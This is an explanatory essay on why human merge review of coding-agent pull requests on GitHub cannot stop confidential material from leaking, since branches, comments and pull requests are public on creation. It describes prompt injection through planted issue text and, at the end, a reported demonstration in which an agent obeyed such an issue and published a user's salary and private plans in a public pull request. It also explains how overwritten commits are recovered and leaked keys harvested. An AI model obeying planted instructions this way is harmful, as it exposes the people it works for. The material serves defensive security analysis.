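# Why human review of agent pull requests does not prevent leakage

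## How pull requests work and what human review is for

Coding agents are language models that read a software repository and act on it through tools, for example by pushing code or posting comments. Many of them work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and develop software together, often in public. The usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is merge review, in which a person inspects the agent's proposed changes, which GitHub presents as a pull request, before they enter the main version of the project. Merge review can keep bad code out of that version, but it cannot prevent private material from leaking in a public repository, where strangers can read the pull request before the reviewer does.

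### One change from start to finish

A repository is roughly a project's folder. It holds all the project's files and the revision history of each. On GitHub, anyone can view a public repository, including people without an account. Only the owner and the people the owner chooses can see a private one.

Suppose a small date-conversion program in a public repository fails on 29 February. A user who runs into the fault opens an issue, which is a post about a problem or a request, with its own comment thread. Anyone with an account can open an issue in a public repository.

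A volunteer decides to fix the fault. She works in a branch, a parallel version of the code, so that her edits don't change the main branch, which is the version the project treats as current. Project members can create branches inside the repository. As an outsider, she doesn't have that permission, so she first makes a fork, a copy of the whole repository under her own account that stays connected to the original.

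She corrects two lines and saves them as a commit, a recorded change with an author, a time and a short message. At first the commit exists only on her computer. Then she pushes it, which sends it to GitHub's servers. Her fork is public, like the repository she copied, so other people can now read her two lines.

Next she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main one. Its page shows her description, the discussion, the list of commits and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Automated tests run, and a maintainer, one of the people who manage the repository, asks in a comment for a test that covers leap years. The volunteer pushes a second commit and the maintainer approves. Somebody then merges the pull request, and GitHub applies the changes to the main branch. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the same stages in the same order: branch or fork, commit,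 pull request, review and merge.

If she had wanted to show unfinished work, she could have opened a draft pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* recommends for sharing work in progress. Nobody can merge a draft until its author marks it as ready, but it is as visible as any other pull request.

An administrator can make review compulsory by protecting the main branch, so that a pull request can be merged only after at least one reviewer approves it and a set of tests passes. These rules restrict only merging, not pushing commits, opening a pull request or commenting on it.

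### Agents, tokens and workflows

A coding agent can take the volunteer's place at almost every stage. GitHub's *Application card*, a description of its Copilot agents, says the Copilot cloud agent picks up a task from an issue or a comment, creates a branch, writes the code, opens a pull request and revises it when people respond. The agent works in a computing environment that GitHub destroys after the session.

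Other agents don't write any of the program. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents on GitHub into four classes by role. Triage agents label and sort new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. CI agents (for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change) run commands on a server. Coding agents in the narrow sense implement changes. All four are coding agents in the broad sense, because they read a repository and act on it. The broad sense is the useful one for leaks, because a triage agent's comment can contain a password as easily as a programmer agent's commit can.

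To do any of this, an agent needs an access token, a string of characters used in place of a password. The token determines much of the agent's read scope, meaning the repositories, files and credentials it can read. That scope can be far wider than the task requires. GitHub warns that a classic personal access token covers all of its owner's personal repositories and every repository the owner can access in any organization. A developer who gives an agent such a token to correct a typo in a public project also gives it access to their employer's private code. The Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, can access only the repository where it is making its pull request.

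Many agents run inside GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service. GitHub describes a workflow as an automated process that can start when an event occurs, such as someone opening an issue or a pull request. Strangers can open issues, so they can often start the agent. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that use agents, from 10,792 repositories, and confirmed 496 flaws that could let outsiders use text to take control of an agent or of the scripts that run on its output.

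### How planted text turns an agent into a thief

Those flaws exist because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads. A language model receives its operator's orders and the document it is working on as one continuous stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which part came from whom. An agent may therefore obey an instruction written into an issue. Issues and comments are well suited to this attack because, as Nakibly and Babo point out, anyone with an account can write them and the maintainers' own agents read them, often while holding a token that can change the repository.

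Obedience alone does not produce a theft. The developer who coined the term prompt injection, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent takes in untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written;
- the agent has some outward channel through which the data can reach the attacker.

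This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing, but ordinary work on GitHub supplies them all. Willison observed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's official connector for language models supplied all three by itself.

An agent that may open pull requests can leak data by publishing it in one, where the attacker can collect it from the project's own page. The Copilot cloud agent has a firewall, switched on by default, that can block connections to a hostile server, but this kind of leak doesn't need one. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the security design of its Agentic Workflows, acknowledges that an agent under prompt injection could search its machine for credentials and then hide them in public issues, pull requests or comments.

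An agent can leak private data by accident, without an attacker, for example by copying an internal address into a commit message or pasting a log containing a customer's name into a comment. This requires only access to private data and a channel to the outside, so defences aimed only at hostile instructions do not prevent it.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The word "safe" can mean two things that security specialists treat separately, integrity and confidentiality. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, following US government guidance, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on who may access it. A saboteur who adds a back door to the date converter damages its integrity. An agent that pastes the maintainer's password into a comment breaches confidentiality without making the date converter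 any less sound.

Merge review is an integrity control. GitHub says one reason to use pull requests is to catch problems before they reach the main branch, and the procedure fits that aim, since the reviewer looks at a comparison of code and can refuse the merge. GitHub is somewhat stricter with agents. Under the rules in its *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work cannot give one of them, so a second person has to review it.

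GitHub also recommends the same review for protecting secrets. Its *Application card* says that the cloud agent's output can expose sensitive information, and advises users to review all of that output thoroughly "prior to merging". Review at that point is early enough to catch a faulty function, but too late to protect a password in a public pull request, because the password is already exposed.

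The reviewer no longer has to be a person either. Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot's review agent submit an approval that counts towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default and still in preview. It can affect how well merge review checks code, but it makes no difference to leaks, because even a perfect reviewer, human or not, would review the pull request after it had been published.

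### The argument in steps

A public write is anything an agent creates that outsiders can read, such as a branch, a pull request, an issue or a comment in a public repository.

1. A leak is complete once someone who is not entitled to the material can read it.
2. Outsiders can read a public write from the moment the agent creates it.
3. Merge review takes place after the agent has created the write.
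4. Therefore merge review cannot prevent a leak that the write itself contains.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so any dispute has to be about them.

The first premise depends partly on how confidentiality is defined. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *confidentiality* collects more than a dozen definitions. Most define it in terms of disclosure, and a critic could argue that text nobody has read has not yet been disclosed to anyone. A stricter definition, drawn from the security rule for American health data, requires that information is not "made available or disclosed" to unauthorized persons. By that standard, a password that sat on a public page for two minutes was leaked, whether or not anyone looked. The stricter definition is also more practical, because the owner of the password seldom knows who looked. Evidence against the premise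 would have to include both a complete record showing that no outsider or automated collector fetched the text and a way to delete every copy. With both, a quick reviewer could undo a leak before it did harm.

The premise that outsiders can read a public write immediately is a factual claim about the platform, and it is the easiest of the three to check. A tester can create a write and look for it in a browser that is not signed in. If GitHub hid some kind of write until a person released it, the premise would be false for that kind but still true for the rest.

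The timing of review is more open to dispute, because people sometimes step in before the merge. According to *Agent execution limits and protections*, a Microsoft training unit on Copilot, the cloud agent prepares its changes on a branch and the user decides whether to turn them into a pull request. That decision comes before the pull request exists but after the agent has created the branch, which is already public in a public repository. A counterexample would be a project where the merge reviewer sees the agent's text before any outsider can. Automatic checks can come early enough. GitHub's Agentic Workflows hold back an agent's writes until it has finished, then filter them before posting. However, this is a control on publication, and a project could have it without any merge review. Issues and ordinary comments never enter the main branch, so merge review doesn't cover them.

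Review cannot prevent the exposure of text that is already in the branch, the description or a comment, but it can still reduce the harm and prevent some further leaks. A reviewer who spots a password in a pull request can have it cancelled within minutes, which may spare the owner most of the damage. If an agent proposes code that would send out the project's secrets when it runs, a reviewer who rejects the code protects confidentiality by protecting integrity. To guard against this, GitHub by default does not run workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access has approved them, because workflows may hold sensitive credentials.

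### Where the argument applies

An agent can leak information only if it can read something that outsiders cannot and write to a place that they can read. For example, an agent that sees only one public repository and holds no credentials has nothing to leak.

Few useful agents have access to so little. The Copilot cloud agent cannot open other repositories, which removes the most obvious source of private material. But the *Application card* lists Microsoft 365, Slack, Teams and Jira among the services that can give it context, and administrators can add secrets to its environment. A team that connects its internal chat to an agent working on a public project therefore meets both conditions, even if the agent has no access to private repositories.

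When the destination repository is also private, the second premise changes, because only people with read access can immediately see a new write. GitHub's *About repositories* lists these people as the owner, anyone the owner has shared the repository with and, in an organization, certain members. Organization owners can always see everything. The argument still holds, but the harm is smaller when fewer people have access. A leak to three trusted colleagues may do no harm. But if a whole company and several outside contractors can open the repository, an agent that also reads the payroll team's files can leak salaries to hundreds of people who shouldn't see them, and merge review will again come too late. Anyone with administrator rights can also make the repository public later.

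## When each kind of write becomes public

GitHub controls reading and writing separately. The owner of a public repository chooses who can commit to it, as the University of Illinois' *GitHub, Repository Scope Definitions and How to Change It* explains. But the owner cannot hide one branch or pull request from people who can see the rest, because GitHub grants read access to a repository as a whole.

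According to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, when an owner makes a private repository public, anyone can see the code, fork it, and view its workflow history and logs. The table below applies these visibility rules to each kind of write in a public repository. A "human gate" here is a person who must act after the agent writes the text and before outsiders can read it.

| Write | Who can read it | From what moment | Human gate first? |
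|---|---|---|---|
| Branch name | Everyone | The push that creates the branch | No |
| Commit and commit message | Everyone | The push | No |
| Pull request title and description | Everyone | Creation of the pull request | Only if the agent waits for its user to create the pull request |
| Draft pull request | Everyone | Creation, not the later "ready for review" | Same as for any pull request |
| Issue | Everyone | Posting | No |
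| Comment on an issue or pull request | Everyone | Posting | No |
| Review comment on a line of code | Only its author while the review is pending, then everyone | Submission of the review | No, if the agent submits its own review |
| Edit history of a comment | Everyone | The first edit | No |
| Workflow log | Everyone | The workflow run | On Copilot's pull requests, yes by default: someone approves the run |
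| Copilot session log | Anyone with access to the repository | When the session appears in the repository's Agents tab | No |

GitHub does not publish a list like this. Most of the rows follow from the general rule for public repositories, but a few need more explanation.

### Drafts, pending reviews and logs

Draft pull requests are no more private than other pull requests. According to GitHub's *Draft pull requests are now available in all repositories* (2025), users on the free plan could create drafts only in public repositories until May 2025, so anyone could read every draft they made in the six years before then.

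Draft status can delay human review. When an author opens an ordinary pull request, GitHub automatically asks the code owners, the people responsible for the affected files, to review it. For a draft, GitHub sends that request only when the author marks the work as ready. If an agent opens a draft in a public repository at nine and marks it ready at ten, the public can read the code for an hour before GitHub asks the code owners to review it.

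The pending review is the only real exception in the table. A reviewer can write several comments on a pull request and submit them together, and only the reviewer can see them until then, so outsiders cannot read the text as soon as the agent creates it. But this delay does not in itself ensure human review. An agent that reviews code can submit its own comments, and a colleague who wanted to check them first would have to use the agent's account to see them.

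If an agent posts a comment containing a customer's address and then edits the address out, readers can still see the first version in the comment's edit history. Removing that version takes a separate step.

Some writes are also easy for a reviewer to overlook. The comparison of old and new code, which has its own tab on the pull request page, contains neither the branch name nor the commit messages. A branch named after an unannounced client reveals the client even if the code contains nothing sensitive. GitHub also warns that a fork and its original repository share data, so people can also use the original to reach anything an agent pushes to a public fork.

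The session log may hold more than all the other writes combined. It records Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used, and people who open a shared session can read the prompts, responses and file changes. Since March 2026, every commit by the agent has carried a permanent link to the log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* states that the cloud agent's sessions are shared by default and "visible to anyone with access to the repository". In a public repository that probably includes strangers, though GitHub does not say so outright. A cautious team should assume it does, especially because users can archive these sessions but not delete them.

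GitLab treats code much as GitHub does. Anyone can read a public project's branches and merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), including drafts. GitLab has more private options for discussion. A user can mark an issue as confidential, which limits it to its author, the people assigned to it and project members with a sufficient role, or write an internal note, which is a comment with a similarly restricted audience. A public project can also restrict its job logs to members. An agent that posted its findings only as internal notes would therefore not make them public, but someone has to set it up that way, because ordinary comments in a public project are public.

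### What the Copilot cloud agent does now

Older descriptions of GitHub's own agent no longer match its behaviour. In September, GitHub (2025) told users of its mobile app that Copilot would create a draft pull request, work in the background and ask for a review when it had finished. Microsoft's training unit *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* still describes Copilot's pull requests as "always in draft state".

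Until 31 March 2026, every task given to the agent required a pull request, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Now the agent can work on a branch without one. The user looks at the changes, asks for corrections and clicks "Create pull request" when satisfied.

The user's decision to create a pull request controls only whether its title and description become public, because the branch is already public by then. According to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, the user can open the agent's branch on GitHub before creating a pull request. GitHub does not explicitly say that outsiders can open it too, but its rule that everyone can see a public repository's code makes no exception for agent-created branches.

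The agent's work becomes public when the agent pushes it. Until then, the work sits in a temporary environment that outsiders cannot open. This may be a cloud sandbox, a hosted machine whose files and unfinished work GitHub saves when the user stops the session. GitHub also keeps any commits the agent has already pushed, so a user who sees a password in the session log and clicks "Stop session" may be too late.

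Whether the user gets to decide about the pull request at all depends on where the task began:

- From the Agents tab or GitHub's dashboard, the agent pushes to a branch and opens a pull request only if the prompt asks for one.
- When somebody assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub has the agent open the pull request itself and request a review at the end.
- When somebody creates a new repository and describes what Copilot should build in it, the agent opens a draft pull request immediately.
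- When somebody mentions Copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, the agent by default pushes its commits straight to that pull request's branch.
- From the planning tools Azure Boards, Jira and Linear, the agent can only create a pull request directly.

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether users of the chat services Slack and Teams can have the agent work on a branch before it creates a pull request. *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says they can try this in a preview version, while the step-by-step guide says these services only support creating a pull request directly. Users can also set up automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new issue, so the agent may push when nobody is watching.

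### A timeline

Suppose an agent is fixing the leap-year fault in the public date converter. Its team has connected it to a private support system, and it copies a customer's name and date of birth from a complaint into a new test. The day might go like this:

- 09:04: the agent pushes its branch.
- 09:05: the agent opens a draft pull request.
- 09:06: the agent posts a comment explaining the test, and repeats the customer's name.
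- 14:00: a maintainer starts the review and notices the name.
- 14:10: the maintainer closes the pull request without merging it.

The review was a success by the usual standard. The maintainer spent ten minutes on it, found the problem and kept the test out of the main branch. But by 14:10 the branch had been readable for 5 hours 6 minutes, the pull request for 5 hours 5 minutes and the comment for 5 hours 4 minutes. Closing the pull request deleted none of them, so strangers could still read all three afterwards.

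Even if the maintainer had opened the draft the moment it appeared, the branch would already have been public for a minute. Reviewers can't start until there is something to review, so a faster response helps only with what happens next, such as warning the customer.

The behaviour that GitHub introduced in March 2026 changes the middle of the timeline but not its start. Suppose the agent's user reviews the changes and decides at 13:00 not to create a pull request. There is then no title, description or comment, which is an improvement because the name appears in one place instead of two. A branch without a pull request probably also attracts fewer readers, but it has still been public since 09:04.

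### What each control protects

GitHub surrounds the cloud agent with more controls than merge review, and they deserve separate treatment because they protect different things.

GitHub lets the agent push either to the branch of the pull request where someone called on it or to a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/". It can't push to the default branch. This protects the code that the project's users download, but it doesn't stop readers from seeing what the agent pushes, because they can open a "copilot/" branch as easily as any other.

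According to GitHub's advice to companies, Copilot also cannot merge pull requests and must follow a repository's rules just as human developers do. This too protects the integrity of the main branch. But the Copilot desktop app has a feature called Agent Merge that follows a pull request through review, deals with failing checks and waits until the conditions for merging are met, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* describes. When a team uses it, human involvement in the safeguard depends largely on which approvals the repository requires.

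Approval before workflows run is different because it keeps the agent's code away from the workflows' credentials until a person agrees. GitHub advises people to check changes to workflow files especially carefully before clicking "Approve and run workflows". In a public repository, this approval also comes before the run prints anything to its public log. Repository administrators can turn the approval requirement off. Even when it is on, it only guards against what the code might do when it runs, because the text of the code is already on the page the approver is reading.

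Limiting the agent to a single repository protects the owner's other repositories. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* reported that when GitHub launched the agent in 2025, it gave the agent access tokens that worked only for the repository where it was working. Of the four controls, this one does the most to prevent leaks, because an agent cannot publish what it cannot read. But the limit is a default, and administrators can widen the agent's access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside data and tools.

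GitHub applies a similar limit to credentials. It keeps one store for workflows and another for agents, and Copilot receives only what an administrator has put in the agent store. For sensitive code and data that an agent can reach anyway, the main defence is the firewall. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists restricted branches, workflow approval and a second reviewer as countermeasures against the agent pushing bad code, but lists only the firewall against access to sensitive information. Parts of this training unit are out of date, but it sensibly treats review as a check on the code. The firewall cannot stop a leak that goes through GitHub itself.

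GitHub runs one check aimed at leaks that can act before publication. While the agent writes code, a scanner searches the new code for secrets, and the agent tries to remove any that turn up. This helps with credentials, many of which have a recognizable format. A scanner of this kind would probably miss a customer's name and date of birth, because they don't look like credentials.

### The best case for merge review

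GitHub puts the human decision at the merge because its security principles for agents rule out irreversible changes without a human in the loop. It gives the cloud agent as an example, which can create pull requests but cannot commit to the default branch. This is right for code, because a bad pull request that nobody merges leaves the program unchanged and wastes only some of the team's time.

Review before the merge also catches many faults. *GitHub Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) reproduces measurements GitHub published in November 2026 of Copilot's review agent, which comes in three versions at different prices. GitHub estimated that the cheapest version found 57% of the real problems in a pull request and the most thorough found 67%. Developers fixed 60% of the cheapest version's critical findings before merging, and 76% of the most thorough version's. These results are for automated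 reviewers, not human ones, but they show that many serious faults present when a pull request opens are fixed before it merges. A project that gave up merge review because it cannot prevent leaks would lose more than it gained.

The other half of the defence is that an agent confined to one public repository, with no extra credentials and no outside connections, has little or nothing to leak. Publishing its work early then exposes nothing confidential and lets other people comment before the work is finished. Merge review is enough for such an agent.

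However, the principle about irreversible changes does not carry over to confidential material. A person must approve code before it is merged or released, which is the step that is hard to undo. Publishing a secret is also hard to undo, but the agent does it without human approval. Private material also reaches a confined agent by routes other than the files in its repository.

Private information can reach the agent through the task itself. When a user starts the agent from Copilot Chat, the session takes in the conversation so far, including anything the user said there about an unreleased product or a particular client. When a user assigns the agent an issue, it receives the title, the description and all the comments posted by then. A user can also assign Copilot an issue from a private repository and have it work in a public one. GitHub displays a warning in this case, which is an early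 form of human review, but a user who clicks past it is judging only the issue and has not yet seen what the agent will write about it in public.

Information can also leak from the agent's working environment. Administrators can give the agent passwords for tasks like downloading a company's private software packages, and agents that run on a company's own machines may be able to reach its internal network. GitHub warns that an attacker who controls the agent may find more credentials in configuration files and workflow logs. After its first run, the cloud agent updates the pull request description and may add a note about resources it could not reach. This helps the reviewer, but if one of those resources is an internal server, the note can publicly reveal the server's existence and name.

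A confined agent can leak information even when every file in the repository is public. Users can assign security alerts to Copilot, and an alert may describe a flaw that outsiders don't yet know about. When the agent pushes a fix to its branch, anybody who compares the branch with the main version can work out where the flaw is and perhaps how to exploit it. The longer review takes, the longer attackers have to use this information before the fix is merged. If the branch in the timeline had held a security fix, and the maintainer had merged it at 14:10 instead of closing it, the fix would have been public for 5 hours 6 minutes while the main version was still vulnerable.

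## What deleting a leaked text can undo

The maintainer in the timeline closed the pull request but left the customer's name on public pages. Deleting the name would have stopped most later readers from finding it, so a defender of merge review could call this the maintainer's mistake. But deletion does not remove copies that other people have already made, and deleting a branch leaves its commits on GitHub.

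### Comments, descriptions and issues

Comments are the easiest to remove. Anyone with write access to the repository can delete one, according to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*, and readers then see only a notice that it was deleted. Editing a comment leaves the old version in the edit history until the comment's author or someone with write access deletes it, according to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*. Readers can then still see who made the edit and when, but not what it contained.

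The opening text of an issue or pull request is harder to remove, because GitHub lets people edit it but not delete it. An administrator can delete a whole issue, but in an organization's repositories an owner must first enable this, as GitHub's *Allowing people to delete issues in your organization* explains.

Since July 2026, repository administrators have been able to archive a pull request, which hides it from everyone but administrators (GitHub, *Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). Other visitors to its address get a "not found" error. This is probably GitHub's best tool for a leak in a description or discussion, because it hides both in one step. However, a reviewer who isn't an administrator can't use it, and GitHub mentions no effect on the branch that holds the commits.

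### Why commits outlast their branch

Git, the program that records revisions, identifies each commit by a hash calculated from the commit's contents. A branch is little more than a name pointing to the latest commit in a series. If the maintainer deletes the agent's branch, the name disappears but GitHub keeps the commits. GitHub lets users restore the deleted branch of a closed pull request, according to its *Deleting a branch used for a pull request*.

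The maintainer could instead overwrite the branch with a version that omits the customer's name (a force push). The old commit then belongs to no branch, but anyone who has its hash can still open it on GitHub. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains that GitHub saves storage by keeping the commits of a repository and all its forks together, so a commit deleted from one repository stays visible across them all. In 2024, Truffle Security's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* warned that outsiders could sometimes reach data from deleted and private forks this way. GitHub had already documented the behaviour as part of its design.

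That warning is two years old, but GitHub's current advice still describes much of the same problem. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists the places where an overwritten commit may survive:

- clones, which are full copies on other people's computers, and forks;
- cached views, which are pages on GitHub that show a commit to anyone with its hash;
- pull requests that refer to the commit.

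The maintainer can't remove the pull request's references, because GitHub makes them read-only. GitHub's support staff can remove them, along with the cached views and the stored data, but only after the maintainer has cleaned up everything else, including forks. GitHub won't provide contact details for the forks' owners. The staff also help only when replacing a credential wouldn't deal with the risk, so a customer's date of birth should qualify but a password usually won't.

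Merge review does make the clean-up easier. Because the maintainer refused to merge the test containing the customer's name, the main branch's history doesn't need rewriting. If the maintainer had merged it, removing the name would have meant rewriting that commit and every later one on the branch. GitHub warns that a rewrite changes the hashes of those later commits and breaks the code comparisons in closed pull requests. A colleague with an old clone can also push the name back by accident, and anyone with an old clone can compare the two histories to find what the owner wanted to hide.

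### What researchers have recovered

Secrets in overwritten commits can be recovered in practice. *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* describes Brizinov's search for commits that developers had tried to erase by force push since 2020. He took their hashes from GH Archive, an independent project that stores GitHub's public feed of events, then fetched the commits from GitHub and ran a secret scanner on them. He found thousands of credentials that still worked and earned about $25,000 in rewards for reporting some of them. One token gave him administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used program for managing traffic between networked services. Istio's team revoked it quickly.

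Brizinov also opened an overwritten commit from January 2015, about ten years after its author tried to remove it. Leon, in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, estimates that the public can still open tens of millions of such commits. These results show that recovery works on a large scale, but not how likely anyone is to recover a particular leak. Most overwritten commits presumably contain nothing worth stealing.

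### Copies that GitHub cannot recall

Some copies leave GitHub by email. Anyone can watch a public repository, and GitHub's *About email notifications* lists comments, reviews and pushes to pull requests among the events that users can receive by email. Notifications about comments include the formatted text, as GitHub's *Notification Email Improvements* announced many years ago. If ten people watch the date converter with these emails switched on, the agent's 09:06 comment puts the customer's name in ten inboxes, and deleting the comment at 14:10 doesn't remove it from them.

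Programs also copy text from GitHub's feed of public events, which anyone can read without an account. For years, GH Archive's copy of the feed was an obvious place to look for text that had since disappeared from the site, but it is now much less complete. GitHub (2025) announced that it would drop some details of pull requests and pushes from the feed on 7 October 2025. Nakibly and Babo found while collecting data for their census that GH Archive has had no pull request descriptions since 9 October 2025, and that by August 2026 it held only about 2% of the volume of new issues. Some of the gaps may have an older cause. In a discussion of missing events started by the developer lukaszgryglicki, a contributor explained in 2024 that the archive's program read only the first of the feed's three pages each time.

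The change to the feed probably makes Brizinov's search harder to repeat on recent data. He recognized force pushes by looking for push events that contained no commits, and GitHub has removed commit summaries and counts from push events.

A stranger is therefore less likely to find a deleted description in GH Archive than before. But the change does little to stop someone who copies text as it appears. GitHub said that events would now reach the feed almost immediately, instead of taking up to eight hours, and that the missing details would remain available through its main API. Nakibly and Babo used GitHub's API to collect the titles and descriptions of 95 million issues and pull requests, every public one created from June to September 2026. A maintainer cannot know who else keeps such a collection.

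### How quickly strangers find a leaked key

Researchers can measure how quickly strangers act on newly public material by planting a working key and recording when somebody tries it. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports an experiment with 75 throwaway repositories, each holding a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. The company made 15 repositories public for each of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, and then hid them again.

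The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight. Nobody outside used a key from the 60-second group. Outsiders used the keys 139 times in all:

| Who used the keys | Uses | Repositories | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation on two rented machines | 126 | 32 | Checked repeatedly that the keys worked |
| One machine running a secret scanner | 8 | 8 | Checked each key once |
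| One other machine | 5 | 2 | Listed servers and databases in the account |

Of the 139 uses, 38 came after Codatus had made the repository private again, because hiding a repository does not stop someone who has already copied the key from using it.

The table also shows that harvesters miss some keys. Even if no two of the three visitors used keys from the same repository, they used keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories, so at least 33 keys went unused, including at least 18 from repositories that were public for more than a minute. But people can read a key without using it. The security company GitGuardian emailed Codatus about nine of the repositories, yet Codatus could not link any use of a key to it. This kind of test gives only a minimum for how many outsiders read the text, and it would not detect anyone who wanted the source code instead of the key.

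When Codatus published these results, it was developing a paid service that alerts customers to changes in repository settings, so it had a commercial interest in worrying findings. Its experiment made private repositories public, which is slightly different from an agent pushing a branch to a repository that is already public. The experiment's author, peternovakdev, inferred that the scanners follow GitHub's public event feed. Pushes appear in that feed too, so the times may well be similar for a pushed branch.

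For *Leaked and Still Live*, published in spring 2026, Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner, committed a decoy AWS key to one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. In the first hour, outsiders used the GitHub key 43 times and the GitLab key twice. Nobody used the Bitbucket key in 48 hours. Truffle Security thinks the main reason for the difference is that programs can follow new commits most easily on GitHub, and estimates that a developer there has about five minutes before scanners pick up a key. One repository per platform is a very small sample, but the estimate is close to Codatus' figures.

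Experiments from before 2025 recorded even shorter times. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* gives its fastest result in the title, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a test by the firm Cybenari in which someone found and used a token within 127 seconds. Both tests predate the current event feed, so their times may not hold today.

When GitHub's scanner finds an AWS key in a public repository, it reports the key to AWS, which automatically removes the key's most dangerous permissions. This can limit an attack considerably. Unit 42's researchers had to remove the restriction by hand to see what a thief would do with a stolen key in *CloudKeys in the Air*, another study from before 2025. But in Codatus' experiment, AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to apply the restriction.

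### Credentials can be revoked, but names and code cannot

GitHub advises people to revoke or replace a leaked credential before doing anything else, and says that this may be enough. A password that no longer works can stay on a public page without giving anyone access. Revoking it doesn't reverse what a thief has already done with it, such as downloading a customer database.

Many owners never revoke a leaked credential. Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working credentials on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 and reported them to users and service providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked, and 63.7% of the developers had not tried to fix the leak. In 33% of the repositories with live credentials, somebody had replaced the credential in a new commit but left the old one in the history, where anyone could still read it.

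Results on GitHub used to be similar. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* tracked 10,000 credentials leaked in public GitHub repositories and found that 74% still worked after 31 days. That study is older, and GitHub's reporting to service providers now helps. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on the other two platforms. A project whose reviewer has just noticed a password should do much better than these averages, which include many abandoned repositories and student projects, but only if the reviewer knows that replacing the text is not enough.

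Personal data and source code can't be revoked as a key can. The customer can't change a date of birth, and a company can't make its competitors forget how its program works. As Codatus puts it, "You can rotate a key; you can't un-share code." Deleting the leaked text is still worthwhile because fewer people will see it, but any copies already made will remain useful to whoever has them.

An unreleased security fix falls in between, because what attackers learn from it loses most of its value once users install the repaired version. A quick reviewer can reduce the harm by merging the fix instead of deleting it.

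### How soon a reviewer would have to act

Suppose the agent in the timeline had pushed an AWS key at 09:04 instead of a customer's name. Based on the 2026 experiments, someone would have had to revoke the key by about 09:09 to stay ahead of the first harvesters, or by 09:05 based on the fastest older result. The maintainer started the review at 14:00. At the speeds Codatus recorded, AWS would have restricted the key between 13:34 and 18:04, so this automatic protection might not have taken effect before the review began.

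To meet a five-minute deadline, a person would have to watch the agent at work and have permission to revoke the key. Truffle Security points out that in many organizations the developer who leaks a credential doesn't have that permission. Even specialists need longer. GitGuardian's *We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in Under a Day* describes a response to passwords and keys exposed in a repository linked to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. GitGuardian's researchers reported the leak through an official channel while also working their personal contacts. They got it taken down in under a day, which is fast for that kind of work but much slower than harvesters, who need only minutes.

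Software can revoke a leaked credential in time. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, an automated workflow found a GitHub token and revoked it 12 seconds after the push. This works only if the scanner recognizes the credential and the service that issued it accepts automatic revocation. Because no reviewer is involved, it supports the case for automation rather than merge review.

A reviewer cannot be sure that deleting the customer's name will undo the leak, however quickly they do it. The 60-second group in Codatus' experiment suggests that a leak removed within a minute will often escape the harvesters. But Codatus hid whole repositories, whereas a maintainer who deletes a branch leaves its commits available to anyone who has noted the hash. Deleting a comment is more likely to work, especially if nobody watches the repository, because the maintainer can remove it completely. Even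 then, the maintainer cannot check whether somebody copied it first.

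## Demonstrated leaks through pull requests and comments

The agent in the timeline leaked a customer's name by accident. Three teams of security researchers have published demonstrations in which they deliberately made agents leak private material onto public GitHub pages. Each team posed as an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account and no access to anything private.

### A salary in a pull request

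Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, published the first demonstration on 26 May 2025. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), its researchers Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe connecting Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official connector for language models. Willison was commenting on their work when he said that this connector supplied all three conditions for theft.

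The account belonged to a test user. It had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects and information about the user. The agent could read all of these repositories.

The researchers, acting as the stranger, opened an issue in the game's repository and planted instructions in it. The user then made an everyday request, asking the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the issue, collected material from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

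By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call, so the user could have prevented the leak by refusing to let the agent read a private repository or open the pull request. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Once the pull request existed, the user could still refuse to merge it, but the salary was already on a public page.

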